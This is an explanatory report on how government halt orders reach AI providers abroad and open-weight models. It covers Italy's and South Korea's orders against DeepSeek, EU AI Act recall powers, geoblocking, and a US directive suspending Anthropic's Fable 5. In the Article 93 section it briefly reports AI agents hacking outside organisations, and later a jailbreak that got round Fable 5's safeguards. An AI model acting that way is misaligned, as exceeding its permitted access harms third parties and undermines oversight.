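# How far national halt orders reach AI providers abroad and open-weight models

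## Halt orders and the routes by which people reach an AI model

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop offering an AI service or model, either to everyone or to people in one country. How much access it cuts off depends on how people reach the model, because a popular model is usually available through several routes that different companies control.

On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had blocked DeepSeek, a chatbot run by two Chinese companies. Its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante Privacy, 2025), described an urgent order, effective immediately, against processing Italian users' data. But the order itself, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), recorded that DeepSeek's website still worked from Italy and that people with accounts could still use the service. The app was no longer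 in Apple's and Google's stores, but the companies had told the authority a day earlier that they had removed it themselves. Weeks later, Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reported that the app was still missing from the stores, but that the website worked, as did the app for anyone who had already downloaded it.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Governments have legal powers to halt a model. One example is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Article 93* of the Act, in the European Commission's official online text as of 27 July 2026, allows the Commission to request that a provider meet its obligations under the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The article concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. Before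 the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

A provider that fails to comply with a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* accordingly treats Article 93 as a power to require action, with removal from the market as the extreme case. Articles 93 and 101 apply only to providers, and neither lets the Commission shut down a model itself, so it has to rely on the provider to do so.

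The AI Office has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, when enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office's first choice is technical compliance dialogue, and the formal powers are reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman reminded reporters that Brussels could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases; Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*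 (2026) notes that the Commission had not before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), but none of these steps took a model off the market.

The Act also distinguishes withdrawal from recall. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from being offered on the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that already have it, or disabling it for them. Article 93 applies both terms to models, but Article 3 defines them only for AI systems. This gap hardly matters for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it is hard to see what a recall would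 consist of if thousands of people have downloaded the model.

### Six routes from a model to its users

Every route to an AI model depends on a file containing its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others publish it for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. They usually publish it on a model hub, a website that stores and distributes weights, such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. Many people call open-weight models open source, but most developers who release weights withhold the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The distinction makes little difference for a halt order, since a user can run the model without the training code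 or data.

| Route | Who controls it | Where that party usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's website | The provider | Its home state, often abroad |
| Provider's app | The provider; Apple or Google controls the store listing | The provider in its home state; the store companies in the United States, with business in most countries |
| Programming interface | The provider | Its home state |
| Third-party host | The company that runs the model on its own servers | Any country with suitable data centres |
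| Product built on the model | The company that sells the product | Often the customer's own country |
| Downloaded copy | Whoever holds the file | Wherever the file is, including the user's home or office |

The website, the app and the programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests directly, all connect users to the provider's own servers. The app store matters only when someone installs or updates the app, so removing DeepSeek's listing did not disconnect phones that already had it. An offshore provider, meaning one with no establishment in the country that wants it stopped, controls all three routes from abroad. The government does have intermediaries at home, the businesses between provider and user: internet service providers, payment companies and sometimes app stores.

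Users can also disguise their location with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country so that they appear to be there. A user in Italy can then appear to be in Switzerland, for example, to a provider that refuses visitors from Italy.

Because weights are portable, third-party hosts can run an open-weight model on their own machines and sell access without the developer's involvement. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that business users often use open-weight models as hosted services. Its measurements from late 2025 show that the "same" model varies between hosts in price, speed and reliability. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) describes software that tests competing hosts task by task and moves live traffic from an expensive host to a much cheaper one that passes. Software of this kind, though designed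 with cost and quality in mind, could also move traffic away from a host that had received a halt order. The replacement might be slower or worse at some tasks.

It is harder to tell which route a product uses. A legal drafting tool may send its requests to the model developer's API, so stopping the API also stops the tool. Or the tool's maker may have its own copy of the weights, and then nothing the model developer switches off will affect the tool. Requests may also go through a broker such as OpenRouter, the platform whose traffic *State of AI* (2026) analyses, which passes developers' requests on to a wide range of closed and open-weight models. A government may have to ask two or three companies, each in a different country, to find out which route an Italian customer's request took.

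A downloaded copy of a model runs on the holder's machine and needs no connection to its developer, so no outside company is involved in running it.

The number of routes depends on whether the developer has released the model's weights. If it has not, every request goes to servers that the developer runs or authorises, so that one company can cut off all users if it obeys a halt order. In January 2025, the same month as the Italian order, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which allowed others to host it. The order named two companies, neither of which was a third-party host serving R1 from another country.

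Whether the routes a halt order leaves open matter depends on why the government issued it. The Garante acted partly because users' data was stored in China. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that an open-weight model can run on trusted domestic machines without sending anything to its developer. An Italian firm running its own copy of R1 that way would not raise the data storage problem. The paper adds that risks in the weights themselves remain and need separate evaluation. Moving a model to a domestic server does little to address a government's concern about what the model can help people do.

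### Four results that "blocked" can describe

A government that announces it has blocked a model may have done any of four things, some much harder than others.

A halt order may have stopped new users from joining but left existing users with access. Removing an app from a store has this effect for the app, and closing registration has it for a website. Even new sign-ups had not fully stopped in Italy on 30 January 2025. The website was limiting registrations, but the stated reason was cyberattacks, and people were invited to try again.

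A second possible result is that ordinary users lose access, including those who already have accounts. An ordinary user here is someone who gives up or picks another chatbot when the usual address or app fails. A provider can cut off these users by refusing everyone who appears to be in the country. Internet service providers can do the same by blocking the addresses that both the website and the app depend on.

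Determined users are much harder to shut out. They will pay for a VPN, open an account with a foreign host or look for the weights on a less familiar site. Bengio and colleagues write that when a hosting platform removes an open-weight model, many casual users with bad intentions face a significant barrier, but motivated ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Stopping casual users may be enough for a government worried about mass use by the public, but not for one worried about a small number of capable criminals, who are the most likely to get through.

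Finally, "blocked" could mean that no copies are left. This is at least conceivable for a closed model, because the developer knows where the weights are unless they have been stolen. It can't be achieved for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall files that other people have already saved.

### Estimating the use that remains

A simple piece of accounting helps to compare orders. Let R be the share of a model's earlier use that continues after an order. For each route, let s be that route's share of all use, c the part of the route's use that the order covers, and w the part of covered use that continues because people get round the order. Then

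R = sum over all routes of s(1 − c(1 − w))

On any one route, the order covers a fraction c of the use, and a fraction w of that continues despite the order. The order therefore stops c(1 − w) of the route's use and leaves 1 − c(1 − w). Multiplying the remainder by s, the route's share of total use, expresses it as a share of the total.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gets 60% of its use through its app, 30% through its website and 10% through third-party hosts. A government has the app removed from the app stores and does nothing else, so the order covers only new installs. Over the following months, new installs would have produced 40% of app use (c = 0.4), but a tenth of that use continues (w = 0.1) because people install the app by other means, such as a foreign store account.

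| Route | s | c | w | Use that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.60 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.384 |
| Website | 0.30 | 0 | – | 0.300 |
| Third-party hosts | 0.10 | 0 | – | 0.100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | R = 0.784 |

About 22% of use stops. The government could accurately announce that the app is no longer available, even though the other 78% of use continues.

With these invented numbers, the order's narrow coverage limits its effect far more than evasion does. If nobody got round the app removal, R would fall only from 0.784 to 0.76. If the order instead covered all app use, including existing installs, and a tenth of that use still escaped, R would fall to 0.46. As long as the order does not cover the website and the hosts, R cannot drop below 0.40, even if everyone obeys on the app.

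Of the three quantities, w is the hardest to observe. The best-studied episode is an earlier Italian one, the suspension of ChatGPT in April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half over the first two business days, but the effect was no longer detectable over the next three. Meanwhile, searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that people quickly found ways round the ban.

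That is good evidence that w was above zero within days, but weaker evidence of its size. Searches for VPNs do not show how many people used one to reach ChatGPT, and some developers may have recovered by using other tools. The drop appeared in releases but not in overall activity, and not among developers without a listed organisation. *Beyond Code* (2025), on the same ban, estimates an immediate fall of 8.7% in Italian developers' productivity. It also notes that users who evade a ban still count as banned in the data, so the measured effect understates the effect on people who lost access.

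The formula also has no term for users who switch routes. In the invented case, the government's order does not cover the website, so someone who cannot install the app can use the website instead, without a VPN or technical skill. If half of the use that stopped on the app moved to the website, R would rise from 0.784 to 0.892, and the order would stop about 11% of use instead of 22%.

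## Orders addressed to a company in another country

A provider controls its website, app and API, so a halt order can cover all three at once if the provider obeys it, but a provider abroad may not. International lawyers distinguish the power to declare that a rule applies to someone (jurisdiction to prescribe) from the power to make that person obey it (jurisdiction to enforce).

Governments readily claim the power to make rules for companies abroad. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge. But the power to enforce such rules mostly stops at the border. Italian officials cannot search an office in Hangzhou or freeze a Chinese bank account unless China lets them. Foreign courts seldom help with enforcement. American courts often enforce a foreign judgment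 over a private debt, but they traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines.

A government therefore has to rely on what the company has, or wants, inside its territory. A court can seize a bank account or data centre there, and prosecutors can question local staff. A company with local customers also risks losing that revenue if it disobeys. A company with none of these may still obey because it hopes to do business in the country, or because its home state presses it to.

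Italy had very little leverage over DeepSeek. Italy's competition authority recorded in a later decision that DeepSeek's two companies had no offices outside China (AGCM, 2025). They offered the chatbot for free and promoted it in Italy only by posting news on their own social media accounts.

### The Italian privacy order

People in Italy had been able to use DeepSeek's website since November 2023, but the app arrived only in mid-January 2025. Downloads rose sharply, and the consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained to the Garante. On 28 January the Garante asked the companies what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China (Garante Privacy, *IA*, 2025). The companies had 20 days to reply, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

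The companies replied the next day. In the same letter that reported the app's removal, they said that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. Since the website still worked from Italy, the Garante concluded that the companies were plainly offering their service there. It issued its order on 30 January, two days after its first questions.

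The order imposed a "definitive limitation" on processing the personal data of people in Italy. Although the Garante acted under an urgent procedure, it set no end date, and it kept its investigation open in case further measures were needed. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so the companies could fully comply only by blocking everyone in Italy. If they disobeyed, they risked a criminal penalty under Italian law and a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

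The order took effect on receipt, so the Garante first had to deliver it. According to Garante Privacy's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), the authority asked the Italian embassy in Beijing for help. The embassy sent the order to the Chinese foreign ministry, but warned that it could not guarantee that the Chinese authorities would pass it on, supply proof of delivery or reply at all. The companies responded to the order, and the Garante eventually inferred from this that they had received it.

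The companies responded that they could not technically block access from Italy. The annual report treats the removal of the app as partial compliance, but the companies had reported the removal the day before the order was issued. The Garante's questions may well have prompted the removal, and the order may have kept the app from returning. The order still had to end access through the website and installed apps, but both kept working. The Garante also wrote to an association of internet providers, without result. The Garante told Longo that its decisions would be impossible to enforce if Italy could not block an unlawful service.

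### Italian commitments on a chatbot under an Italian ban

Two months after the order, another Italian authority, AGCM, opened a case against the same two companies, and this time they cooperated. AGCM objected that DeepSeek did not properly warn users about hallucinations, which are answers containing false or invented information. The site had only two short notices, both in English, stating that the content was AI-generated and "for reference only". One appeared below the chat box and the other inside answers on sensitive subjects.

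AGCM opened the case on 2 April 2025. DeepSeek asked to see the file in August, proposed remedies and attended a hearing in September, and revised its proposals in November. On 16 December AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement and made DeepSeek's commitments binding.

DeepSeek promised to display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, another on the registration page, and a third with answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also promised to translate its terms of use into Italian and work on reducing hallucinations in its models. AGCM noted that DeepSeek had never before customised its site for a particular country. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the measures and 120 days to report back. If it failed to do so, AGCM could reopen the case and fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. For repeated failures, AGCM could suspend the company's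 business for up to 30 days.

The company seems to have kept at least the part of the agreement that users can see. In January 2026 the site already displayed a longer warning when a reporter set the language to Italian, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe*. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) confirmed in April that the Italian warnings were in place. It is much harder to check whether the models now hallucinate less.

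One of DeepSeek's commitments is hard to reconcile with what it had told the Garante. It agreed to show its Italian terms by default whenever it detected an Italian IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and its rough location. A company that can recognise visitors from Italy can also block most of them. Some would get through with a VPN, so DeepSeek may have been right that it could not block everyone, but that does not explain why it did not block any of them.

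AGCM's file also contains direct evidence that the chatbot was running more than ten months after the privacy order. On 10 December 2025 the authority's officials asked DeepSeek how it was and asked it to explain Pythagoras' theorem, and it answered both questions. The officials were testing whether it worked like a search engine, because the communications regulator had argued that it did and therefore fell under the EU's Digital Services Act.

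The latest official accounts date from the spring and summer of 2026. The Garante's annual report still describes the order against DeepSeek as definitive and mentions no lifting of it. The Garante's president had presented the report to parliament by early July, according to Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*. So one Italian authority had forbidden DeepSeek to process the data of people in Italy, while another was holding it to promises about how it would serve them. DeepSeek's website was available, now with warnings in Italian.

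### South Korea's ten-week pause

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, also started with questions, which it emailed to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025 because the company had no representative in the country. DeepSeek's reply was very different from the one it had given Italy two days earlier. It admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched the service worldwide, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, an analysis of how regulators had responded to the company by early 2026.

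On 15 February DeepSeek removed its apps from the Korean stores on the commission's recommendation. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reports that people who had already installed the app or used DeepSeek on a computer could continue to do so. The commission could only advise them to delete the app or avoid typing in personal information.

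The research firm Wiseapp Retail estimated that about 1.2 million smartphone users in South Korea used DeepSeek in the fourth week of January, making it the country's second most popular AI app after ChatGPT. The commission told reporters that it had no estimate of its own, so it had no baseline from before the pause for measuring how far use fell.

During the pause, DeepSeek appointed a local representative in February. In March it let users opt their conversations out of AI training and submitted a privacy policy in Korean. It also added an age check. The commission had found that the company was sending the full text of users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped new transfers on 10 April.

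DeepSeek's app returned to the Korean app stores on 28 April, 72 days after it left. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had accepted the commission's recommendations only in part. The commission had told DeepSeek to delete the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine, and an official said nobody had yet verified the deletion. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, the recommendations became legally binding once DeepSeek accepted them. The company had to report its compliance within 60 days, and the commission planned to inspect it at least twice a year.

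During the pause, people in South Korea had almost the same access to DeepSeek as people in Italy. In both countries, the app was missing from the stores, but the website and installed apps still worked. DeepSeek's cooperation improved how the service operated in South Korea but did not make the halt more complete, which South Korea had not asked for.

### Why DeepSeek cooperated with some authorities

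| Authority | What it wanted | What DeepSeek did | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante, from January 2025 | An end to processing the data of people in Italy | Removed the app, but kept serving users in Italy | Website and installed apps |
| South Korean privacy commission, from January 2025 | A pause in new downloads and changes to privacy practices | Paused downloads for 72 days and made most of the changes | Website and installed apps; new downloads again from 28 April |
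| AGCM, from April 2025 | Clear warnings about false answers | Agreed to Italian warnings and terms | Everything that was available before the case |

*DeepSeek One Year Later* offers several reasons for the contrast between South Korea and Europe. One is that the Korean commission had a reputation for tough enforcement and had ordered the destruction of an AI model in a case involving Kakao Pay. But Kakao Pay, unlike DeepSeek, is a Korean payment company with a domestic business to protect. Another is a Korean rule, strengthened in April 2025, that requires foreign companies with a local subsidiary to use it as their representative. This rule can hardly have influenced DeepSeek, which had no subsidiary there and had been cooperating since February.

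The analysis also suggests that South Korea mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country did, which is more plausible given how quickly the app had caught on there. DeepSeek could also do without Italy. The analysis cites Microsoft research that put the company's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and describes its share in the West as low. But commercial value cannot explain why DeepSeek negotiated with AGCM for months over the Italian market after telling the Garante that it was not in that market.

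The size of the demand explains more about how DeepSeek responded. AGCM and the Korean commission both asked for changes that let DeepSeek keep its users, and it could make most of them cheaply. The Garante asked it to give up all its users in Italy at once. A company with no assets in a country loses its users there if it obeys such an order, and risks a fine that the authority probably cannot collect if it doesn't. Judged by the penalties alone, DeepSeek had more reason to obey the Garante, which could threaten larger fines than AGCM and a criminal penalty as well.

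Timing probably mattered too. The Garante sent its questions to DeepSeek, which reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, in the week its app became famous worldwide, and issued its order two days later. AGCM's case took more than eight months, and by the end the law firm Fieldfisher was representing DeepSeek. Three cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

An order to stop can still work on a foreign company that wants access to the market. In 2023 the same regulator halted ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted to stay in Europe, so it made changes, and the regulator lifted the ban within weeks. The US company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, had no establishment in the EU either. According to Garante Privacy, it challenged the authority's April 2025 decision in court, which suggests it thought the decision could hurt it.

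### Clearview AI and the fines nobody collected

Clearview AI, an American company, has tested European enforcement for longer than DeepSeek. It copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that lets police identify people from a picture. It has no office in the EU and has said it has no customers there.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the order that came with the fine. In September 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. The EU fines total €95.7 million, excluding that threatened penalty. The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop collecting the data of people in their countries, and several told it to delete what it already had.

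By October 2025 no European authority had announced collecting any of this money. That month the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, arguing that the regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. The Dutch authority had already said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Both approaches rely on managers travelling, because Dutch or Austrian courts can reach a manager who enters the country even if they cannot reach the company.

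Clearview did contest the British regulator's fine of about £7.5 million, imposed in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, ruling that Clearview's work fell outside British data protection law because it served only foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that ruling and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal. By then, more than three years after the fine, the two sides had litigated only jurisdiction to prescribe. Even if the regulator wins on every point, it will still need a way to collect the money from the United States.

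American courts did not have this difficulty. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses across the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company. The stake was worth an estimated $52 million at the time.

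In one respect, orders are harder to enforce against Clearview than against a chatbot company. Clearview can collect photographs of Europeans without having any European users, so it loses nothing if Europe shuts it out. A chatbot company needs to reach its users, so governments can also act against it through the businesses that connect it to them.

### Duties to appoint a local representative

Several laws try to make foreign companies easier to reach by requiring them to appoint someone inside the territory. Under Article 27 of the GDPR, most companies that serve people in the EU but have no establishment there must name a representative in a member state, whom regulators and users can contact. DeepSeek had not done so when the Garante acted. Luxembourg's regulator warned in February 2025 that without a representative it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their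 rights.

The Greek authority addressed this omission in a separate order on 21 May 2025, which instructed DeepSeek to appoint a representative. A week later the company reported that it had chosen Prighter, a firm in Vienna that provides this service, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. *DeepSeek One Year Later* concludes from this that Article 27 is a powerful enforcement tool.

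The Greek order quickly led to the appointment of a specialist firm, but hiring one costs little. The Italian order remained unfulfilled. On 6 May, the Berlin data protection authority asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps in Germany or bring its data transfers into line with the law. DeepSeek had done neither by late June, a month after the appointment, when the authority turned to Apple and Google.

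A representative solves the problem the Garante had with its embassy, because an authority can send an order to Vienna instead of Beijing. However, having a representative to contact does not give the authority access to the company's money. The EU's data protection authorities say in joint guidelines that they cannot hold a representative liable for the company's own breaches of the GDPR. The English High Court reached a similar conclusion in 2021, when it refused to let a claimant sue a representative in place of the foreign company.

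Authorities can fine a company for having no representative, but that fine is as hard to collect abroad as any other. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the US company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 for several violations, including appointing its EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

Similarly, Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a non-EU provider of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative before it puts a model on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must give up the role and tell the AI Office why. The provider is then in breach until it appoints a replacement.

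Article 54 exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption spares small developers some paperwork, but it also leaves the AI Office with no one in the EU to send requests to about many open-weight models.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires only large foreign companies to appoint a representative. A company without a Korean address must do so if it had revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or at least 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million users a day in South Korea over three months. Wiseapp's figure of 1.2 million DeepSeek users covers a whole week, so it is unclear whether the app would have met the daily user threshold even at its peak. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won (about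 $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

A fine like that is trivial for a company the size of OpenAI or DeepSeek. These duties work mainly on companies that have already decided to comply, because the duties give the regulator someone to contact.

### Help and resistance from the home state

Real power over an offshore provider lies with the government of the country where it has its staff and servers. DeepSeek would almost certainly refuse Italian users if Beijing ordered it to, but there is no sign that Beijing did. The Italian embassy could not even guarantee that the Chinese authorities would pass on the Garante's order. As other governments restricted the app, China condemned what it called the "politicisation of economic, trade and technological issues", according to Godbole (2025) in *DeepSeek*.

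Governments can agree to help each other, and they have some reason to do so on the most serious risks. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. After a dangerous incident, one government could use such a channel to ask the other to restrain a company on its territory, though the other could refuse. Neither seems likely to use it for a complaint about a privacy policy, like Italy's.

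A home state can also make it risky for its own companies to obey a foreign order. The clearest example concerns 4chan, an American message board, though the case did not involve an AI product. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked 4chan for information under the UK's Online Safety Act. 4chan did not answer, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 plus £100 for each further day, for up to 60 days. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that Ofcom's demands had no force in the United States and violated 4chan's right to free speech.

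In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote to large technology companies to warn that they might be breaking American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy foreign rules, including the Online Safety Act. The warning did not cover a company that refused to serve British users, since that would not affect Americans. But an American AI provider that changed its model for everyone to satisfy a foreign regulator could face legal trouble in the US.

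Most of these obstacles disappear when a provider's home state orders a model stopped. The US government did not need an embassy or a local representative to deliver its directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic is an American company.

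## Providers shutting out users by location or nationality

A provider that obeys a halt order for one country has to work out which of its users are there. The usual method is geoblocking, in which the provider itself refuses users who appear to be in certain countries. OpenAI did this in Italy in 2023, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all bar people in China from their chatbots. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic a harder task, because its directive also covered foreigners inside the United States.

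### How a provider works out where a user is

Before a user has typed anything, the provider looks up the IP address of the user's request in a database that matches ranges of addresses to countries. If the country is on the provider's blocked list, the server refuses the request. This first check takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, so a provider can repeat it for every request.

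An IP address may not show where a user is, because the user may have a VPN or work for a company that sends all its traffic through a head office abroad. Providers therefore look at other signals too, mostly when someone opens an account or pays. Early users of ChatGPT, for example, needed both an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, *Where there's a will there's a way*, 2024).

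| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where the connection appears to be | VPN users; staff of companies whose traffic runs through another country |
| Phone number | Which country's phone company issued the number | People who moved and kept their number; numbers that belong to someone else |
| Payment card | Which country the card's bank is in | Everyone on a free plan; people who bank abroad |
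| Account records | The address the customer gave, and where the account has been active over time | False addresses; new accounts with no history |
| Identity document | The holder's name and usually nationality | Where the holder is now; whether someone else uses the account |

The signals are more useful in combination. If an account has a German phone number and a German card but connects from Italy for a week, its owner is probably on holiday, but if it connects from Italy every day for a year, the owner probably lives there. The provider still has to decide how much doubt to accept. Refusing every address that belongs to a known VPN turns away people in permitted countries who use a VPN for work, while waiting for stronger evidence lets more people in the barred country through.

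Business customers' users are harder to locate, because when a company uses the API, the provider sees the address of the company's server, while the people using its product may be anywhere. In July 2024 OpenAI tightened its blocking of countries it does not serve, after it kept detecting API traffic from China.

### Why nationality is harder to test

People's internet connection, phone number and bank depend on where they live, but often not on their nationality. A French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco has a Californian IP address and probably an American phone number and bank card, so she looks the same to an AI provider as an American colleague. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up for a cloud AI service with an email address and a form that does not ask for their nationality. A provider could easily add the question, but it would have to rely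 on users to answer truthfully.

A provider needs documents to check the answer, and under American export rules a passport is not always enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules define a "foreign person" as someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. If the French engineer gets a green card, which gives her permanent residence, she stops being a foreign person even though her passport is the same. A provider would therefore need immigration papers from some users and have to notice when their status changed.

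It would also need help from its business customers, since only they know who works for them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that foreign employees and contractors can reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools, automated agents or other systems that send it requests. Some of those systems switch to the newest model automatically, so a company may not know it is using a restricted one.

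### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

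Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got round some of its safeguards (a jailbreak). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

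A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1pm Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up and argued that the jailbreak was minor. It received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21pm, and Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10pm.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as an order to suspend all access by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter's legal term, "foreign person", is slightly narrower because it excludes permanent residents. But the letter also covered any user abroad, according to Herrera and Nolan, so it presumably applied to Americans in other countries, whom Anthropic's description left out.

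The letter legally imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Under the rule on "deemed exports", sharing controlled technology with a foreign engineer in California, for example, counts as sending it to the engineer's own country. Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences, but it faced criminal and civil penalties if it kept serving foreigners in the meantime, and it later explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

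The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter arrived, even though Anthropic publicly disagreed with the decision. American courts could enforce the order against Anthropic, which had also kept the weights private. Fable 5 was also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, but those companies are American too.

People in other countries lost access, and their own governments had no part in the decision. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that British MP Al Carns said UK hospitals had been piloting the model. Several European politicians called the episode proof that Europe needed its own AI systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that other people can unplug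 infrastructure they control.

A worldwide shutdown is also much harder to evade than geoblocking. From the night of 12 June, Fable 5 was not available in any country, so a VPN did not help. In the earlier formula, w, the share of covered use that continues through evasion, was close to zero. Users could still switch to another model, such as Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 or a Chinese open-weight model. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reported that some American companies were already adopting Chinese open-weight models to cut costs.

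### Users who lost access although the directive did not cover them

The directive allowed American citizens and permanent residents in the United States to keep using both models, but they lost access along with everyone else. Geoblocking could not have preserved their access while complying with the directive. Suppose a model has 100 million users, 70 million abroad and 30 million in the United States, and 1.5 million of those in the United States are foreign persons. Geoblocking would cut off the users abroad but leave those 1.5 million with access.

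| Group | Users | Does the directive cover them? | Does geoblocking stop them? | Does a full shutdown stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People abroad | 70 million | Yes | Yes, apart from those who evade it | Yes |
| Foreign persons in the United States | 1.5 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| Citizens and permanent residents in the United States | 28.5 million | No | No | Yes |

The provider could stop about 98% of the people the directive covers by refusing every connection from abroad. But it would still break the law each time one of the other 1.5 million, the foreign users inside the country, used the model. Because it could not tell them apart from the country's 28.5 million permitted users, it would have to block all 30 million, cutting off 19 permitted users for every foreign one.

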